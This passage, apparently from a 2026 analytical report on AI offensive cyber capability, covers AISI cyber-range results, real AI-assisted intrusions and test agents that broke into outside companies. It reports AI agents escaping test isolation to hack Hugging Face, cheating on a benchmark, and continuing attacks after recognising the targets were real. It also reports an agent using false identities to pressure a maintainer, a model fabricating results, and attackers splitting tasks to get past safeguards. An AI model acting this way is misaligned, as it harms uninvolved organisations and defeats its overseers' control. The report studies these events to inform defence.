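Opus 4.6's results suggest that a few hard steps stopped it. If all steps were equally difficult and each run ended at the first failure, an average of 16 steps would imply a success rate of about 95% per step, and about two of the ten runs would be complete. Opus 4.6 completed none. Under these assumptions, that would happen by chance roughly one time in eleven, so the evidence is weak. But GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, showed a similar pattern, keeping pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalling.

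In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps per attempt. It failed on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking such systems.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts per version, the increase from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could be luck. The first completion of Cooling Tower is clearer evidence of progress. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so models from more than one company could do it.

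Both ranges were easier than a well-run company network. In each, the agent started with access to the network, the designers had deliberately left a way through, and nobody was defending the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. By July, The Decoder was reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of the newer Claude Mythos 5.

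### How fast the tasks are getting longer

AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can finish. It estimates how long an expert would need for each of its puzzles, and then calculates a model's time horizon, which is the puzzle length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes of expert time.

Dividing the number of months by the doubling time gives the growth over any period:

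later horizon = earlier horizon × 2^(months / doubling time)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024. In a year, a horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of faster growth.

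Other estimates are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that used ten security professionals for comparison and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering from figures by METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons. But these studies all use much the same method, so they may share its faults.

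One weakness is that AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Another is that only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI could no longer use them to find its limit.

The token limit also affects the result. To keep old and new models comparable, AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the budget for its ranges. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. AISI later found that raising such limits changes both how capable models appear and how fast they seem to improve. The doubling time is good evidence that models are improving rapidly at this kind of task, but it is a poor basis for predicting the month in which a model will manage a particular attack.

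### Zero Energy

AISI responded to these results by building harder ranges. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built the range with the American security company SpecterOps and that the NCSC helped review its security design. The simulated network has separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated machine for administrators, protected internal traffic and detectors on its computers.

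The most important change was that AISI did not plant a way in. The Last Ones had a designed route through it, so a solution certainly existed. In Zero Energy, the agents were given only the goal of taking administrative control of the research section, and they had to look for weaknesses that the designers had tried to avoid.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models. The table adds median times and costs from Zorz's account of the technical report.

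| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. These results show that its success was not due to chance, but they do not prove that it almost never fails, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve runs about one time in twenty. An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

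GPT-5.6 Sol failed this test completely, although it had done very well on The Last Ones. Success on a weakly defended network with a planted route evidently did not predict success on a better-defended network without one. AISI notes, however, that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

The jump from no successful runs to success in every run looks like the effect in the 32-step calculation. AISI's description of the runs also suggests another explanation. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Such a new ability could get an agent past a step that had stopped every earlier run, without making it much better at the other steps.

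AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing it, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI gives this rating to a model that can either develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is relevant to the second condition.

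It is debatable how well protected the target was. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but that this "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This finding and the Zero Energy result can both be right, because Irregular tested different targets and Zero Energy had some gaps in its protection.

### What the conditions leave open

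AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, and its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), states that the results do not reflect performance with those safeguards on. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than before for risky requests, and that it vets people who want broader access. The results therefore give little indication of what an ordinary customer could do.

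These test results are a better guide to what someone could do after getting around a model's safeguards, or with a model that has none. People can download open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and often remove their safeguards easily. AISI found that the leading open models of mid-2026 performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, an open model could match GPT-6.2 Astra during the first half of 2027. But AISI measured the gap on open models that had not yet matched the large jumps of April 2026, and warned that the gap did not predict whether they would.

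Zero Energy's automatic detectors were running, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or removed the intruder. The results therefore can't show whether an agent could avoid detection on a monitored network or keep its access once somebody noticed it. Irregular's evasion scores are a reason to doubt that an agent could avoid detection, since they barely changed while the other scores rose to 100%.

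The intruders in Mandiant's cases often went unnoticed for weeks, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted less than a day. An agent that makes many failed attempts might be noticed much sooner than a careful human intruder, but only if someone is monitoring the network.

AISI also mistakenly gave the agents more access to internal systems at the start than intended, so they did not first have to compromise an outward-facing machine. They had no passwords, but AISI considers their position equivalent to that of an attacker who already has a foothold. At Harrow, this would be like starting with the gateway already compromised. The successes are therefore good evidence about models' ability to move through a network, but much weaker evidence about their ability to break into one. The finding is still relevant because criminals gain footholds every day through phishing and unpatched gateways.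 AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

Some smaller differences also made Zero Energy easier than many company networks. AISI had turned off one Windows protection that worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. Zero Energy also had no cloud services, real users or old, forgotten systems, which could have helped the agents by leaving them less to search or hindered them by leaving fewer possible ways in.

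Other conditions probably made the models look weaker than they are. A larger budget, better supporting software or a person to steer the agent might improve the results. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That seems fair for what the models can do inside such a network, but not for their chances against a company with an alert security team.

Cheating by models is a problem across the field. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If testers miss it, they can credit a model with a skill it did not use. Agents can also leave the test environment. AISI kept Zero Energy off the internet, but in another exercise, which compared two ranges over 122 runs, it found that agents had acted against real people and organisations.

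In response to the Zero Energy results, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organisations that progress in such models changes the risks they face. Harrow can therefore no longer count on an intruder needing days of skilled work to get from one machine to the payroll.

### Comparisons with people

AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $2,000 of work. A full run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. None of these runs completed the attack, though, so the low prices bought only part of the expert's work. The fairer figure is

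cost per success = cost per run / share of runs that succeed

If an $85 run succeeded three times in ten, each success would cost about $283 on average. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time on Zero Energy, so its typical cost per success was close to the median of $168, although its fastest run cost $50.

No similar trial has been run with people on Zero Energy, so the size of the model's advantage is unknown. Thesis9 criticises reports that the model did in five hours what took people five months, because people spent those months building the network, not attacking it. A skilled human team might have needed days or weeks to break in.

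According to Axios' *AI models are perfecting their hacking skills*, researchers at Stanford University had their agent, Artemis, and ten human researchers look for flaws in a real network belonging to the engineering department, and Artemis did better than nine of the ten. The setting was more realistic than a cyber range, but the task was to find flaws, not to carry out a whole intrusion, and ten people are too few to represent the profession.

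AISI reports that, in a similar test on its own research platform, one model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' work and data, at a cost of less than £150. The attack needed five separate steps. AISI's engineers could understand it once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

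## AI-run intrusions seen in real attacks

After a real attack, investigators have to work out from the surviving records how much of the intrusion a model carried out and how much people did. Testers on a cyber range don't have this problem because they start the model themselves. The real attacks that investigators have described so far differ mainly in how often a person had to step in.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

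In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that it broke into a handful of them.

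Human attackers chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. Their software divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then mapped the networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen logins and sorted the data it found. A person had to approve the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen logins and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

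Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but it does not define a unit of work. Humans accounted for between 1% and 14% of the time in that example, but a much larger share of the decisions, because the attack could not begin until a person agreed to it.

Claude also invented some of its results. It reported logins that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its output. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

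Many security researchers were unconvinced. The report contains no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses that other defenders can search for in their own records. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* treats this as the main omission. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the same complaint from Kevin Beaumont, who also challenged the MIT paper on ransomware. It also quotes another researcher, Daniel Card, who called the report "a marketing stunt". The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator worried by the case that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want rules written in their own favour.

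The complaint about missing indicators is justified, because without them outsiders can't check the account. The marketing objection is weaker, since Anthropic volunteered that its model had made up results and that the attacks on most targets had apparently failed. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* describes a third objection, that agents could not yet do multi-step work on their own and were not much better than decades-old hacking tools. This was reasonable in November 2025, but models have since completed whole simulated intrusions. The same article notes that the attackers used common open-source tools, which defenders already know how to detect, and Anthropic agrees that the tools were ordinary.

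### What most attackers use models for

The espionage group scored 100, the maximum, on the risk scale that Guru and colleagues developed for their study of 832 banned accounts. The average account scored 46.8. The scale adds points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm, so an account can score fairly high without any known victim. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose in the study, but this does not show that successful attacks rose.

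The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4. Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk user, but part of that link is probably due to their scoring, which weights lateral movement heavily.

The espionage group used 30 techniques from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, and several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out for the software that linked the steps together, for which the catalogue has no entry. The number of techniques also varied little with skill. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users employed about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. Investigators can therefore no longer assume that an attacker who uses many techniques is an expert.

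Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers later cases, from December 2025 to August 2026, including a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable and says they "aren't typical misuse", WDBO reports. They show what some lone criminals can now do, but they are not enough to establish that AI has removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals, which is how CyberScoop summarises the report. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, thinks well-resourced state groups still have an edge in long, targeted operations.

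Malware that queries an AI model while it runs, such as PROMPTFLUX, PROMPTSTEAL and HONESTCUE, leaves few decisions to the model. HONESTCUE requests a piece of code from the model at a point fixed in advance, and the model does not choose a target or decide what to do next. Such malware, which Google called "still nascent" in November 2025, therefore adds little to the evidence on autonomous intrusions.

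### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

In September 2026, Google described an attack that seems to have needed much less supervision than the espionage campaign. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) summarises Google's report, "From Prompting to Autonomy", which covers April to June. A group probably seeking money broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used an AI coding chatbot and written instructions to set up a team of agents. The agents compromised thousands of credentials, such as passwords and access keys, in under six hours. They fixed their own errors and changed internet addresses without an operator. Their traffic came from the victim's own addresses, so it looked legitimate.

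Accounts differ on how the attack began. SiliconANGLE reports that the attacker broke in before assembling the agents, while ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that agents carried out the first break-in too. If SiliconANGLE is right, the case shows that agents can rapidly exploit access that someone else has gained, as they also did in AISI's ranges. The figure for stolen credentials does not show how many still worked or what the group did with them.

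John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said that "we can assume" all attackers are using AI in some capacity. That may be a sensible assumption for a defender, but it doesn't measure how many attackers use AI. Google also said in the same report that it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used on real targets.

A campaign in August reached many more organisations than the roughly 30 that the espionage group had targeted. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) reports that attackers used language models to test known vulnerabilities and compile lists of targets, then attacked hundreds of organisations that ran PaperCut, Australian print-management software.

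### Attack frameworks and the European Commission

An attack framework is software that directs one or more agents through the stages of an intrusion. Security firms use such software to test clients' networks with permission, but intruders can use it too. In November 2026, the FBI warned about ARTEX, a framework that its developer had released for free in July. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) explains that the user states a goal in ordinary language and the framework passes the work to agents, which run on an outside model. Attackers mostly chose cheap Chinese models. The developer said the tool was for authorised testing and withdrew it on 8 October, but copies remained in circulation.

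The FBI says that various attackers have used the ARTEX framework since at least August, and that some gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting a victim. It links ARTEX to attacks on South Korean financial institutions, in which intruders took the personal information of about 67,000 people.

The FBI also lists a breach affecting customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service, but two published versions of the alert differ on its extent. In one, the breach "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems. The other, reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), mentions only "attempted sign-ins" to them. Attempted sign-ins may fail, so the intruders may have entered far fewer systems. Similarly, researchers found 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, but that figure counts installations, and some may belong to legitimate testers.

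The best-known victim of an AI-assisted attack in the autumn was the European Commission, which detected the intrusion on 22 October and confirmed it on 19 November. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called the attack an "AI-generated cybercampaign" (Cameron, 2026, *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack*). The EU had never before reported an attack that used an AI tool, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026).

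*European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation services for more than ten days. Some of that disruption may have come from the Commission's decision to take several applications offline as a precaution. Investigators found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff in general and knew of no ransom demand. But the Commission said it had notified "affected individuals", so the attack may have exposed some people's data.

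Regnier confirmed that the attackers had used AI tools, but did not name the tools or say who was responsible. The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026) reports that an EU official told Politico that CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, had identified ARTEX. The Commission's confirmation is useful evidence because a victim gains little by exaggerating an attack, although blaming AI can make a breach look less avoidable. The confirmation does not establish how much of the attack ran without human involvement.

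### Warnings from four more countries

In the second half of November, agencies in the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Italy and India published warnings of their own.

NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reports "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors reported incidents involving attack frameworks. Some incidents took internet-facing services offline, and others gave attackers a foothold from which agents could continue the attack. The NCSC gave no figures, so nobody outside the agency can tell how large the rise was.

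The Swiss cybersecurity agency confirmed five attacks that used AI agents, the first known in the country. Four succeeded. Three targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded but caused no major disruption. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that the agency named neither the victims nor the attackers. The victims included small and medium-sized companies that came forward voluntarily.

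Four out of five is not a reliable estimate of the agents' success rate, because a company is more likely to notice and report an intruder who got in than one who failed, and the agency may never hear of most failures. In its first notice, the agency said the agents had succeeded in every case known at that point. Within two days, its director gave the figure of four out of five in an interview. A failed attack that came to light in between would explain the difference, but the agency has not said so.

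Italy's national incident-response team described campaigns it had observed first-hand, in which AI agents broke into a large number of systems within a few hours. The agents worked in parallel without human input and changed their approach within seconds when something failed. The team did not identify a victim or give a total.

The Indian warnings describe the clearest financial harm. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports on an advisory from CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, about unauthorised payments at banks, other financial firms and companies that handle payments for them. The attackers altered business records or approval arrangements, and the normal payment process then sent out the money as if the transfers had been properly approved. CERT-In gave no total, but another government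 body, the Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre, described unauthorised transactions worth tens of millions of rupees.

In one campaign against Indian firms, agents cut the time between first access and final impact from days to a few hours. At Harrow Valves, that could mean the money is gone by Monday morning, before anyone has had a chance to notice the changed supplier record. CERT-In did not say how much of the fraud the agents carried out themselves. Altering an approval record requires knowing how a particular business pays its bills, and a person may have supplied that knowledge.

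### Old weaknesses attacked faster

The agencies largely agree about how these attacks work. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". These weaknesses include passwords left in shared code, systems with default logins or no login, and badly configured cloud services. The Swiss agency reports that agents often scan for known vulnerabilities that organisations have not patched. The NCSC also says the tools offer nothing a typical attacker could not already get.

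Yet the NCSC also says that attack frameworks provide "an uplift in capability". Both statements can be true, because an agent using ordinary methods can still do far more work than a person. A human intruder who fails to get through Harrow's gateway may move on to another company, while an agent can go on to try the supplier portal, the old test server and every login it finds. The FBI says that ARTEX is particularly good at finding neglected systems like these.

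Low cost affects who becomes a target, as it does in phishing. To use illustrative figures, suppose that one company in 200 has a weakness that an agent can use. At $500 of skilled labour per company, each successful entry would cost an attacker $100,000 on average. At $2 of computing per company, it would cost $400, so the attacker might no longer bother to choose targets carefully. The Swiss victims included small and medium-sized companies, which fits this explanation.

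Attack frameworks also leave many traces because they send large numbers of requests, many of which fail. The NCSC considers this an advantage for defenders but warns that future frameworks may leave fewer traces. In Italy, investigators found that each action looked like normal traffic on its own, so the signs of an attack are the number, timing and order of the requests.

The alerts from a noisy attack help defenders stop it only if somebody responds in time. If an agent starts on Harrow's network at two in the morning and has an administrator's account by five, an alert that an analyst reads at eight will help explain the attack but comes too late to prevent it. The FBI likewise says that ARTEX's traffic may well trigger alerts but leaves defenders little time to coordinate a response.

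### A system with no human in the loop

On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a system that went further than any of these. Investigators had found one of the attackers' servers exposed on the internet, with software that connected several agents to several language models. The software monitored popular web applications for new patches, identified the flaw each patch fixed, wrote an exploit for it and ran the exploit without human approval.

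The server also held stolen data that pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as the victims. Comments in the files were in Russian, but on their own they are weak evidence of who was responsible, since anyone can write or copy Russian comments. Google did not name a group or state.

Otto described the operation as what Google believes to be the first cyberattack run entirely by AI, with no human involved at any stage. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst who co-wrote the Google report, made a narrower claim, telling Information Age that it was the first example Google had identified of attackers using language models to automate finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it to gain access. Costello was more cautious still and described a system "set up to" go from a published fix to an attempted break-in.

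The narrower descriptions fit the evidence better. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a comment in one of the system's settings files described it as a "pilot". The stolen data show that whoever ran the server had real victims, but not that the automated system broke into every one. The server also held separate scripts for guessing passwords and installing hidden programs on websites, which a person could have run by hand. Somebody also built the system and paid for the models, and may have chosen the kind of website to attack.

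The claim that this was the "first fully automated cyberattack" also needs qualifying, because automated intrusion is much older than language models. Worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, have spread without human direction since the 1980s. But a worm uses exploits its author wrote, while this system wrote its own for flaws that had only just become public. Other agents may also have acted without approval before November. Italy's investigators describe agents that ran without human input, and in the summer an OpenAI agent broke into the AI development platform Hugging Face, though not as part of a deliberate attack. The system is probably best described as the first publicly documented one that criminals built to develop exploits from new patches and break into systems without human approval. That is still a considerable change from September, when Google had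 seen nothing of the kind in use.

Other groups are also moving towards AI-run intrusions. Google saw attackers use freely available frameworks against an American aerospace organisation and several organisations in Asia. It also found a group linked to China building its own framework, probably for espionage.

### How investigators infer that AI was used

The AI company whose model an attacker used usually has the most direct evidence, because it can read the requests. Anthropic based its 80 to 90% estimate partly on the pace of those requests, which peaked at several operations per second, and wrote that this "proves" the model was working autonomously. The pace rules out a person typing each request, but a script could have sent a fixed list just as fast, so pace alone can't show that the model was choosing the next step. To show that, an investigator has to read what the model was asked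 and what it did with the answers.

An attacker's own server is the next best source. It can show how a system works, but finding a program there does not prove that it ran successfully against a given victim.

Most victims have only their own logs. FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), published on 5 December, lists the typical signs of an agent as faster decisions, quick changes to requests that have failed, and the use of newly found credentials. (By "super intelligence" the FBI means the same AI agents that other agencies describe, not systems more intelligent than people.)

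Speed is the weakest of these signs because ordinary scripts are fast too. Suppose agents carry out 10% of the intrusions a team investigates, and very fast bursts of requests appear in 90% of those but also in 20% of the rest. Only a third of the intrusions with fast bursts would involve an agent. Now suppose the intruder also corrects failed requests within seconds, in ways that fit each error, and that this happens in 80% of intrusions by agents but only 2% of others. If the two signs are independent within each group, about 95% of the intrusions that show both would involve an agent.

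ARTEX may leave its name in the traffic it sends or in its file names, which makes it easy to recognise. But the FBI warns that attackers can change this name, for instance to make their traffic look like an authorised security scan. A different attacker could also copy the ARTEX name to mislead investigators.

The rise reported by the NCSC began in September, soon after attackers started using a framework that often identifies itself. Part of the rise could therefore come from attacks being easier to recognise, although that would not explain the four successful Swiss attacks or the Indian payments. The national warnings are also not fully independent, because agencies share intelligence and the FBI's alert draws on research published by others.

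Investigators will miss some cases because a careful attacker can slow an agent down, remove its labels or use it only to plan. Google suspects that one group linked to China ran open-weight models inside cloud systems it had already broken into, where no AI company could see the requests.

People can also suspect AI in incidents that did not involve it. In mid-November, a Microsoft 365 outage, a halt to flights across the United States and problems at major banks coincided with the FBI's first alert. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reported on 17 November that officials had not linked any of these disruptions to ARTEX, AI or a cyberattack, and that several had turned out to be technical faults.

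## Research and test agents that entered real companies' systems

Some of the AI-run intrusions of 2026 came from research and testing rather than from criminals or spies. AI companies, government institutes and security firms run agents to measure what models can do, or to find weaknesses before an attacker does. Several of these agents, often with their safeguards switched off, broke into the systems of organisations that had no part in the test.

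### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where people publish AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an autonomous agent system that broke into part of the company's production infrastructure and spread through it over a weekend. The system reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets, and confirmed that its published software was clean. The company did not know who was behind the attack or which model the agents used, and it reported the attack to law enforcement.

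Hugging Face first noticed the attack through its own AI system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts. It then had AI agents reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It had first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator submitting real attack commands from an attacker, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. It also closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

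On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark that *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes as 898 problems built from real software flaws. The models ran with reduced safeguards in an environment that should have kept them off the open internet, but they got out and searched Hugging Face for the benchmark's answers. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

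According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers between 10 and 13 July, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but it never reached a released product. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also used other people's accounts on four other services. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data, but the agents took over a cluster of the company's research computers.

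The two companies linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents by comparing evidence. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, OpenAI's security team traced an alert about unusual activity to the company's own agents, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. OpenAI then stopped the test and later blocked access to the research model. OpenAI's first announcement said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but by then Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and published an account of it.

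OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission and exchanging messages with others. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. In early July, the agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. OpenAI removed their access and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. The company accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs.

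Hard tasks seem to have driven much of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems (22%), yet these made up 93% of the problems that the agents discussed with each other. Most of the agents had already obtained an answer by cheating, but they continued because they had inferred that the scoring program would also check their method. OpenAI's version of the program did not check it, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

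Some agents declined to take part, writing in their reasoning that the attack was unethical. One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm, but went ahead after another agent told it to. OpenAI reports that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also says its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI improved this monitoring with hindsight, so the monitoring may work less well against a new kind of misbehaviour.

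### Disclosures by other developers

Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's announcement, and more disclosures followed. The table's entries for Meta and Google rely on press reports quoted by Willison (2026), and both companies confirmed those reports.

| Organisation | Disclosed in 2026 | Did an agent enter an outside system? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Yes, at three organisations |
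| OpenAI (a separate case) | 4 August | Yes, one website |
| AISI | Early August | No organisation's system, but briefly one outsider's isolated test environment |
| Meta | 5 August | Yes, at one company |
| Google | 18 September | Yes, at three companies |

All of these cases except AISI's happened in tests run by Irregular, the company that later assessed GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that their models were told they had no internet access, although a set-up error had left them connected. Because the four companies' cases share one tester's set-up, they are weaker evidence of a general problem than four unrelated failures would be.

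The list may also count one victim twice, because Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) each describe a test whose fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and it may be the same website. If the fictional firm were called Harrow Valves, for example, an agent that could not reach it might attack a real company of that name.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six of them led to a break-in. In the most serious case, the agents took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, harmful code that Mythos 5 had put online ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials from it to gain further access.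 The earliest case dated from April, but the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed anything.

Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. The false instruction explains why the models started attacking, but it explains less well why Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs after writing in its reasoning that the target was real. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, but wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. Anthropic warns that three isolated incidents aren't a controlled comparison and can't show that newer models behave better.

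Google says its model also ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real. Meta attributed its case to a configuration error by Irregular. Scientific American reports that the error gave Meta's model internet access and that the model then exploited a vulnerability at another company.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in about a fifth of its 43 runs. The runs were not independent, because later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused it. According to the technical report, as quoted by Willison, an outsider who was suspicious of the code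 ran it in an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly access. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its first alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

### Cathedral's deliberate intrusion

In October, a security startup called Cathedral deliberately sent agents into Anthropic's business systems. The agents got in through third-party software in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that they were the sales, personnel and IT systems. The data included meeting notes, internal messages and details of pay and job offers, according to *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), from the news-summary site AiSeek.

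Abdullahi reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not source code, conversations with Claude or the model weights (the files that make up a trained model). Anthropic said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the company's bug bounty rules. Cathedral said it had followed the accepted standards for security research.

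Both sides have a point about severity. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards, so it is very important that Cathedral's agents did not reach them. But many criminals look for pay records and internal messages, as the intruders at Harrow did. AiSeek reports that Anthropic had detected some of the activity before hearing from Cathedral and cut off access the same day. That is quick by ordinary standards, but an agent that can find a way in within 12 hours may also have time to read a lot before the day ends.

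A researcher who goes beyond what a bug bounty allows is in a weak position under its rules, even if they meant well and their findings are useful. Responsibility is clear in Cathedral's case because it chose its target, whereas nobody chose to attack the victims in the laboratories' accidents.

### Keeping tests isolated

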